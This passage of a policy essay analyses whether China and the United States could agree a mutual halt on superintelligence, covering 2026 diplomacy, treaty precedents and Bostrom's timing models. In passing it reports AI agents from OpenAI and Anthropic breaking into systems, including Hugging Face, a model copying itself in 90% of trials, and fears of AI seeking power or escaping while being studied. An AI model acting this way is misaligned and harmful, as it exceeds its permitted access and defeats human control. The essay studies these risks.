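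The phrase about human control was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China published in October 2023, so its use in Shenzhen doesn't show that the year's accidents had alarmed Xi. Two weeks after that initiative, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but none of the 28 stopped building them. The change in 2026 was that Xi made the appeal in person, twice in two months, to a president who had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Neither account of his remarks records him asking for a limit on development.

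He may have had other reasons to make it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing urgently needs to stop American export controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best hope. Talking about shared risks is an easy way for the Chinese government to stay on good terms with Trump.

There is also some evidence against Tegmark's view that the party will stop superintelligence to protect its own power. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on controlling the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi seems to regard AI more as a help to the party's control over online life than as a threat to it. This concerns today's AI, and he might see superintelligence very differently. But a leader who has found AI useful for keeping power may be slow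 to see it as a threat to that power.

### Whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence

The DigiChina specialists drew different conclusions from the same summary of the April 2025 session. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China expects to win by using AI throughout its economy and doesn't see itself in a race to AGI. She points out that the government has concentrated on making data and computing power widely available rather than backing a few companies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks the leadership probably sees falling behind as an existential threat, and sums up its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy".

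Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a think tank, takes a position between them. She thinks officials tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She rejects the assumption that the party would forbid an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence, on which Tegmark's argument depends. She expects the party to promote the technology while looking for new ways to govern it.

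The specialists also disagree about how worried Xi is. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns until then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, note that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such a document, but that Xi doesn't name a technology or describe a scenario. They think the session plausibly covered the most extreme risks, though this is unconfirmed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary doesn't mention large language models, let alone superintelligence, and Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo, works mainly on computer vision.

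All of this dates from spring 2025. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as pursuing superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. The government let the company carry on. China could therefore end up with a superintelligence project without a government plan, if the government just lets its companies pursue one.

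The Chinese government could certainly stop its AI companies. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. So a treaty depends less on whether Beijing can control its companies than on whether it wants to. Loke's reading is more hopeful for advocates of a halt, because a country that mainly wants to apply AI could keep doing so with existing models. On Triolo's reading, China would agree only if it were sure that the United States had stopped too.

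Some prominent Chinese scientists share the advocates' fears. FLI lists Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the signatories of its 2025 statement. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. Singer notes that Xi's description of AI as a "public good" echoes a 2024 statement from a series of international scientists' meetings that Yao helped to convene. Ideas from such meetings may therefore reach the leadership. But Singer also describes the safety movement as a minority in Chinese technology policy, and Yao's signature shows little more than that the authorities tolerate his view.

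### What China's policies show

In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that came much closer to MIRI's concerns than any of Xi's speeches had. It mentioned a future risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, added preventing loss of control to its principles. At least some Chinese officials have therefore thought about the problem. But the framework is guidance and doesn't require any company to stop a project.

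China's binding AI rules don't address the risk from superintelligence. According to Wagner and Zhou, Chinese regulation in 2025 focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer certain generative AI services to the public, but the rules exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public. A halt would have to cover the training of powerful models inside companies, which the 2023 rules leave out.

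China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi said at a summit in November 2025 that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", and officials suggested Shanghai as its home, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The proposal shows that China accepts international rules in principle. But its aim is to spread AI, especially to poorer countries, and Ding wanted every country to have a say in the rules. MIRI's draft would instead have the United States and China jointly decide who may buy advanced chips. Chinese diplomats would find that embarrassing to defend in Africa or Latin America, but China might still accept it, since it already has a veto in the UN Security Council and has never offered to give it up.

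The industrial programmes are much larger than the safety ones. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Most of AI Plus could continue under a halt, because it is about using AI rather than building ever stronger models.

China's drive for independence in chips would be harder to reconcile with a halt. Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own, although he thought they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If that is right, China is giving up computing power now to be independent later, and a government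 willing to do that won't readily let foreign inspectors count its factories' output or agree to a joint cap on production.

China chose all these policies while the United States was racing. The United States has never offered to stop, so these policies are poor evidence of how China would respond to such an offer.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. The only earlier agreement on the subject came in 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

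Xi's visit to Washington in September produced written commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. They set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November. The main difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". Trump claimed Xi liked the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

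The governments left the most important details open. The White House did not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has clearly promised, for example, to report that one of its companies lost control of a model for an afternoon and then recovered it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which rules out anything like a treaty organisation for now.

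The November meeting in Shenzhen produced less, at least on paper. According to The Straits Times, Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's appeal for human control but doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report published on the day of the meeting, said the two governments still had to settle the channel's details.

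Bessent is the only source for the most specific result of the talks. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations by itself. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a vague exchange sound firmer than it was. Either way, nobody can hold China to it. The reported agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so a country could follow it while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

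Chinese officials would have found it hard to tell what the United States wanted. Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same trip, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Days earlier, his government had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

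The year's diplomacy shows that both governments want to avoid a crisis caused by an accident or a misunderstanding. Rivals can want that and still compete as hard as ever. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years.

### Whether more evidence would persuade them

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models partly tested whether evidence changes Chinese leaders' views, because Chinese officials could read the public reports. Xi then raised human control of AI with Trump, but he repeated language his government had used for three years, and he announced no restraint on Chinese developers in either meeting.

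Advocates of a halt can fairly reply that newspaper stories about hacking are a weak version of their case, and that no one knows what Xi's advisers have told him about extinction. Chinese researchers have also produced evidence. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an Alibaba model copied itself in 90% of trials when given the right tools and told to do so. A May 2026 commentary from Fudan calls AI risk a shared issue that "may transcend bilateral geopolitical interests" and warns that no country can remain immune. These are academics, but Chinese leaders may trust them more than they trust American campaigners.

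METR's finding that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic might convince Chinese leaders that control is slipping away, or that the United States is pulling ahead and China must hurry. Because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, they can't check which conclusion it supports, and they might suspect exaggeration. The worst incidents also involved American companies, so an official who already shared Ding's confidence in Chinese regulation could blame them on American carelessness.

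American experts have seen most of this evidence and still disagree about whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 99%. The Politburo has no obvious reason to settle on MIRI's estimate. It might agree that the danger is serious but conclude, as Amodei does, that better testing and a slower pace are the right response.

### What a halt would offer the country behind

A country that expects to lose a race has a reason to want it called off. In the earlier illustrative model with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country with only a one-in-five chance of winning would value the race at about 0.32 and a mutual halt at 0.7. A halt would protect China from an American superintelligence that China might have no other way to stop. MIRI's draft would also make AI chips easier for China to buy, give it a veto over most collective decisions and admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. The United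 States has refused China most of these things for years.

The bargain looks worse to Chinese leaders if they expect to catch up, because American companies would keep whatever advantage they had when the draft took effect. China could no longer narrow the gap by distilling American models, because the draft also limits further training of existing models. If the strongest American models can already speed up research in other fields, that advantage might grow during a halt. China could demand access to those models or a ban on running them, but the US government would dislike both demands.

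China has already faced the choice of whether to negotiate arms limits while behind. In 2019 and 2020, when the American nuclear arsenal was nearly twenty times the size of China's, the first Trump administration pressed China to join arms talks with Russia. China refused, and its chief arms control official said it would be happy to take part if the United States first came down to China's level. The Soviet Union likewise accepted limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up.

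But China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. It had finished its last series of tests less than two months earlier. The treaty is the best precedent for a halt, because a country that was far behind accepted a limit that preserved the leading country's advantage in knowledge. It also suggests that China might agree to a halt once it had built what it considered the minimum it needed, and might speed up while it negotiated.

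Beijing would probably also ask whether a halt was just a better-enforced chip ban. Its state media treated Amodei's call for pacing that way, and American officials often say they want to stay ahead of China. A proposal paired with new chip restrictions would look like another attempt to contain China. One that began with American companies visibly stopping their largest training runs would be hard to explain as containment because it would set the United States back more than China, but that would also make it hard for American politicians to offer.

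### How China has treated inspectors

China regularly admits international inspectors when the rules are clear and apply to many countries. It has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. But as a nuclear power, China chooses which civilian sites to offer for IAEA inspection, and its weapons programme is excluded.

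China has been much warier of inspections that start with a foreign accusation. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had been delayed at sea for weeks, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologise. Chinese officials remember the episode as a humiliation, though halt advocates could cite it as a success because the inspection cleared a country that American intelligence had wrongly accused.

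Three years later, in the negotiations on the test ban, China tried to make on-site inspections difficult to start. It wanted two-thirds of the treaty's council to approve each one, and it objected to inspections based on national intelligence, which it associated with spying. The final treaty requires 30 votes out of 51 and allows evidence from national monitoring. MIRI's draft should suit China on the approval of inspections, because China could veto any challenge inspection on its territory. But China's past positions suggest that it would strongly oppose the draft's reliance on national intelligence and the permission it gives for unilateral attacks.

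Two more recent cases are discouraging. In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of COVID-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A halt would need inspectors in Chinese laboratories for decades, and relations over Taiwan, which Xi raised with Trump again in Shenzhen, are unlikely to stay calm for that long.

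The United States has also refused inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and China says it still wants to negotiate such a system. Countries that have long refused inspections may later accept them. Soviet governments opposed inspections on their territory for decades, then accepted them in 1986 and 1987 after Mikhail Gorbachev decided that arms control was worth the intrusion.

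### Signs that would distinguish the possibilities

Three interpretations fit what China has said and done so far. Its leaders may care mainly about falling behind, and talk about human control of AI because doing so commits them to nothing. They may fear losing control but trust their own regulators and want to keep building. Or they may be willing to stop if the United States verifiably does the same. The table lists what we would expect to see if each were true.

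| What to watch | Mainly afraid of falling behind | Afraid, but trusts its own rules | Willing to stop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's requests in the AI dialogue | Fewer chip controls | Shared tests and incident reports | Limits on training, with ways to check them |
| Rules for Chinese developers | Content and registration, much as now | Safety tests that also cover unreleased models | Legal power to stop large training runs |
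| A serious accident at a Chinese company | Secrecy | A warning to Washington and stricter rules at home | A stop to the project and a request that Americans do likewise |
| An offer of trial inspections | Refusal, or endless delay | Access to a few sites that China chooses | Access to chip factories and to sites that Americans choose |
| An American offer of a mutual halt | Demands for chips first, while training continues | A narrower counter-offer | Talks about inspections and dates |

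Some of these signs could appear soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and China could tighten its rules for unreleased models on its own at any time. Tighter rules would be stronger evidence of the leadership's fears than another speech, because Chinese companies would lose time by obeying them. To find out how China would respond to a mutual halt, the United States would have to propose one with terms specific enough to accept or refuse.

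## How the date of arrival changes the case for a halt

The sooner superintelligence might arrive, the sooner the United States would have to make such an offer, but whether it should make one depends much more on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues say the date is hard to predict and base their case on the 10% risk of extinction, which they consider unacceptable whenever superintelligence arrives.

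### What the date adds to the argument

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The chance of a catastrophe within five years is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If the chance of arrival were 50%, the risk would be 5%. If the catastrophe were human extinction, even a 2% risk would mean an expected 166 million deaths, so someone who thinks superintelligence is probably not near can still have good reason to act.

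The 2% is the risk of leaving companies free for another five years, not the whole risk from superintelligence. If somebody will build it eventually and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe is 10% whatever the date. A later date mainly reduces the risk governments take by waiting to impose a halt.

An earlier arrival also increases the danger, because it leaves researchers less time to work on alignment. If their work cut a 10% risk by a twentieth each year, the risk would be about 6% after ten years and below 4% after twenty. Forecasts of 2027 or 2028 therefore make a halt more urgent and also support the premise that nobody will have solved alignment in time.

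Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, wants a ban on superintelligence, though he doesn't expect it soon. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% confidence interval of about three years to more than a hundred. He prefers an open-ended moratorium to a pause because, under a moratorium, development would resume only if society found a compelling case for it. His interval implies roughly a 10% chance of arrival within three years. He thinks governments should prepare for that while also building institutions that may take a decade or more.

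### Whether there is time for a treaty

Agreements usually take years to negotiate. The table shows how long five of them took from the start of serious talks to entry into force, though when serious talks began is partly a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years | Early 2029 |
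| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years | Mid-2031 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years | Late 2031 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years | Mid-2033 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | 2044 |

Even the fastest of these would come too late for 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Four of the five would be in force before Ord's median of 2038, and all five before 2050, when the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI.

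The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, resembles a halt in that a few companies made most of the chemicals, as a few companies now make most AI chips. But those companies expected to sell substitutes, and the original agreement only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals over about a decade. A company that wants to build superintelligence has no substitute for it, and no government in 1987 feared that giving up aerosols would make it lose a war.

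The Partial Test Ban Treaty took five years to negotiate, but the final round of talks lasted less than two weeks. Negotiators finished quickly because they avoided the hardest problem, inspections, by banning only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance and leaving underground tests legal. The United States and the Soviet Union then went on developing weapons through underground tests. A quick AI deal might similarly stop only the largest training runs and still allow the research that makes smaller ones dangerous.

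The closest precedent is the INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers destroyed missiles they had already built and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty took six and a half years to negotiate and bring into force, and much of that time was deadlock, including a Soviet walkout in 1983. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to separate these missiles from other disputes. The two sides signed about nine months after that, and the treaty was in force within fifteen months of his decision. This supports MIRI's point that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a change of mind suddenly creates it. However, the 1987 negotiators could use years of earlier work on missiles, and comparable work on AI has barely started. That is a good reason to draft agreements and test inspections before leaders want them.

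Governments can also stop before they have a treaty. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated, with no inspections. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded more than fifty devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. So an informal stop can begin quickly, but a government can use it to prepare for when it ends.

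A similar suspension of large training runs would be easier to check than most of what MIRI proposes, since inspectors could confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is generally wary of halts but thinks the United States and China might suspend training for a fixed period if they were about equally advanced. Amodei wants companies to set common standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

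A near date makes an emergency stop more important than a complete treaty, but it doesn't make work on the treaty pointless. Ord argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even half its expected value because AI could arrive first. It would still be the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a project that produces results sooner.

### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence is decades away, an early halt would stop companies from improving AI during years when better models might have been useful and fairly safe. It would also postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. Bostrom makes the strongest published case that the loss from this delay would be enormous. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

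About 62 million people die every year, so about thirteen years of ordinary deaths equal the 830 million expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction. The comparison assumes that an aligned superintelligence would immediately prevent nearly all ordinary deaths. That is optimistic even by Bostrom's standards, but the comparison explains why he doesn't treat waiting as safe.

His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have on average about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises average life expectancy whenever

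(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if research makes superintelligence safer over time. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it declines, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best wait in years is

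(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 30 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

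The longest waits are justified when the risk is very high and declines slowly, because waiting helps only while safety is improving fast enough to matter and has not yet improved enough. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view of the risk, and on their assumptions the formula supports a halt of about thirty years. Bostrom mainly challenges people who argue for a long halt from a 10% risk.

He tries several refinements. If people care less about the distant future, or value their thousandth extra year of life less than their tenth, the best wait usually gets longer. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, the best wait gets shorter. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early date and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight would favour speed. None of these refinements changes his general conclusion that the best wait is usually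 a few years at most.

Bostrom's result would change if it counted future generations, which he deliberately leaves out. In 2003 he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the AI risk only against other threats to humanity's survival. In that model, waiting makes sense as long as each year of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by more than the other threats raise it. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 2% of its value annually, the best wait is about 37 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives no wait for the same AI risk.

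Still, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. In the example, the wait ends while the risk is still just below 5%. So even someone who gives full weight to future generations may have to accept a risk that Scher and colleagues would find hard to justify.

Counting only average years of life also raises a moral problem. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of people who die. If so, the simple model would favour killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the acceleration he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

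Countries could slow superintelligence without giving up most of what AI can do. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a version of Plan A. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. But the scenario lets companies keep deploying more capable AI, whereas MIRI's halt would forbid training most such systems and so give up much more of what AI can do.

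A ten-year halt postpones superintelligence by about ten years whether it starts in 2027 or 2040. An early halt is less worthwhile if researchers learn less from today's models than they would from later ones. It might also collapse before it was needed. With the 2% yearly chance of collapse used earlier, an agreement signed twenty years before superintelligence was possible would have a one-in-three chance of collapsing in that time.

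### Alarms that nothing follows

Bostrom also worries that a pause could come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe occurs, the people who gave them lose credibility.

Earlier warnings and forecasts have already given skeptics reasons to doubt new ones. Companies ignored FLI's 2023 request to stop at GPT-4 and trained much larger models without causing a catastrophe. When Kokotajlo pushed back his dates in January 2026, a Hungarian outlet ran a headline saying that the end of the world had to be postponed. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the technology blog Tech Trenches responded to Amodei's November essay with "I have heard this song since 2019." The blog also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company delayed anything.

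According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest critics of *AI 2040* argue that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so delaying it isn't worth much sacrifice. Some cite the radiologists whom AI was supposed to replace.

Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a low estimate of the risk. If someone is undecided between the 2% estimate above and the view that there is no danger, five years without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the 2% estimate only from 50% to about 49.5%. But voters and legislators seldom reason this way, and a forecast that names 2027 will look plainly wrong if 2028 is uneventful. Advocates who rely on a date to create urgency may therefore find it harder to win support for a halt later, when it might matter more. They would reduce this risk by arguing mainly from the danger and giving a wide range of dates.

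### Stopping now or waiting for a trigger

Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also expect a halt to become harder to enforce. Companies keep buying chips, and inspectors have to worry about the number they can't find rather than the share. If 5% of the world's AI chips remained unaccounted for while the total doubled, one million missing chips would become two million. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't yet have large secret AI facilities, but may build them once they understand what superintelligence could do. More companies might also learn to make advanced chips.

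These are good reasons to start counting chips now, even if superintelligence is decades away. They are weaker reasons to stop training now, because governments could build the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher propose while development continues. If the danger turned out to be distant, this would have sacrificed far less than a halt.

Ord thinks an agreement between the United States and China would also be easier to reach later. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to superintelligence they would only have to look at what existing systems could do. Leaders who believed their own families were in danger might need little persuading. This argument assumes gradual progress. Ord warns that self-improving AI could fit five years of progress into one, without the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that warning harder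 to dismiss.

An agreed trigger, like the one in the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty, is meant to get the benefits of waiting without relying on luck. Amodei's proposed law would apply a similar principle within one country. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a new model internally, and a regulator could block a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

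How well a trigger works depends on its tests. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would pass them 51% of the time. Such tests would usually catch a terrible system, but they can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In Bostrom's model they still improve decisions, because developers can release apparently safe systems sooner and hold back systems that keep failing. They would be a poor trigger for someone who considers a 10% risk unacceptable.

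The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If governments still needed two years to bring an agreement into force, the tests would have to detect the danger two years ahead. If the treaty were already in force and inspectors were at work, a few weeks' warning might be enough.

#### Saving the pause for last

Bostrom favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive once the dangerous system exists, because researchers could examine it instead of guessing from weaker systems, and could use its abilities to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very fast safety progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate before progress becomes very slow. In most versions of this model, the best pause lasts between a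 few months and a few years. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start the period of fast safety progress earlier.

If Bostrom is right, that counts against a halt like MIRI's. But the rates of progress in his model are assumptions, and a late pause would require the leading developer to stop just when continuing offered the greatest rewards. He acknowledges that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead, so a pause of a year or more would need rivals to stop as well. Researchers would also be studying a system that might deceive them or escape. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any wide release of a system that Bostrom would call AGI.

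A late pause therefore requires much of the same preparation as an early halt. Without that preparation, a government that planned to pause at the last moment might be unable to do so.

### Catch-up when a halt ends

A halt may make later development more dangerous if some kinds of progress continue. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving while companies trained no new frontier models. When the halt ended, developers could then advance much faster than if they had never stopped, and people would have had no experience of the systems in between.

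*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, applies this objection to *AI 2040*. In that scenario, software progress pauses from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, developers would have about 10,000 times as much computing power as when it began. Work that once took more than a year could in principle take an hour, although real research would not speed up in exact proportion to computing power. The plan allows this growth partly because extra computing power could also help with safety research, but Forethought thinks the plan could make the danger it is meant to reduce much worse.

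MIRI's draft reduces this problem by restricting research and letting the United States and China cap chip production. The problem remains because countries would keep their existing chips and might make more. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose most of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose instead to keep the chips and rely on inspections and enforcement.

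Others would rely more on restricting hardware. Ord suggests extending restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter proposes severely limiting the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. Such a plan would leave less unused hardware for a sudden race, but efficiency gains would gradually make small clusters more dangerous.

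How a long halt would change people's behaviour is uncertain. Many companies might develop AI to just below the limit and wait there, ready to race. Ord thinks it is also possible that investors would give up on superintelligence and the ban would come to seem normal. He gives the example of human cloning, which scientists mostly don't attempt because they think it is wrong. The example is encouraging about norms, but cloning never offered a country the prospect of military dominance, as superintelligence might.

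In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 gives two reasons why *AI 2040* does not recommend a complete halt: it would almost certainly collapse, and it would give secret projects more time to succeed. Yet in the same online discussion, one of the scenario's authors calls a complete halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Both plans would be safer if governments agreed beforehand to lift any limits in small steps, though the schedule would not bind a country that had already left the agreement.

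### Findings that would move each side

People who prefer to wait should reconsider if independent investigators find the same acceleration at OpenAI or Google that METR found at Anthropic, and publish enough evidence for others to check. They should also reconsider if tests keep failing to warn of dangerous abilities. Before a company trains each new model, testers could write down which dangerous abilities they expect it to have. Frequent surprises over several models would make an agreed trigger hard to defend, but accurate predictions would remove much of MIRI's reason for stopping now.

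A full count of AI chips, repeated a year later, would show whether waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. If more chips were missing the second time, even someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have a reason to avoid delay. If the number shrank, governments could prepare now and halt later without making enforcement harder.

If 2028 passed without the advances predicted in forecasts such as Lifland and colleagues', those forecasts would be less credible and a halt would be less urgent, but we would learn little about whether superintelligence would be safe. Advocates of an early halt should concede more if alignment methods developed on one generation of models kept working, without major changes, on much more capable ones. That would support Bostrom's view that researchers learn most by continuing. If the methods failed without warning as models improved, the late pause he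 favors would come at the most dangerous time.

Medical progress could change Bostrom's answer. He calculates that if people became confident that doctors would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence for fifty years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He thinks a delay that long might then make sense.

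## How much political support a halt has outside China

Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop work on superintelligence if the other does. In 2025 Scher and colleagues conceded that their treaty lacked the necessary political will, but they and other advocates argue that it could appear suddenly once leaders understood the danger.

### Sudden changes of mind

Governments do sometimes change course that fast. In October 2010 Germany's parliament voted to keep its nuclear power stations open for an average of twelve more years. The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011, and by the end of June the same parliament had voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. But Germans had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, so a large movement was ready to use the accident to press its case. France kept its reactors, and China went on building new ones after a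 short break. A disaster can therefore lead quickly to a national ban without leading to a worldwide one, which is what MIRI wants for superintelligence.

Events since 2025 have tested the claim on a smaller scale. Less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence and cited the attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By the end of September, the heads of several AI companies had asked for a slower pace.

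The American government's position on international control barely changed. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump made much the same argument at the UN a year later. The incidents of 2026 led some politicians to change their proposals but did not change what governments were willing to give up. Nobody died in those incidents, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed many people.

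### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsored the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

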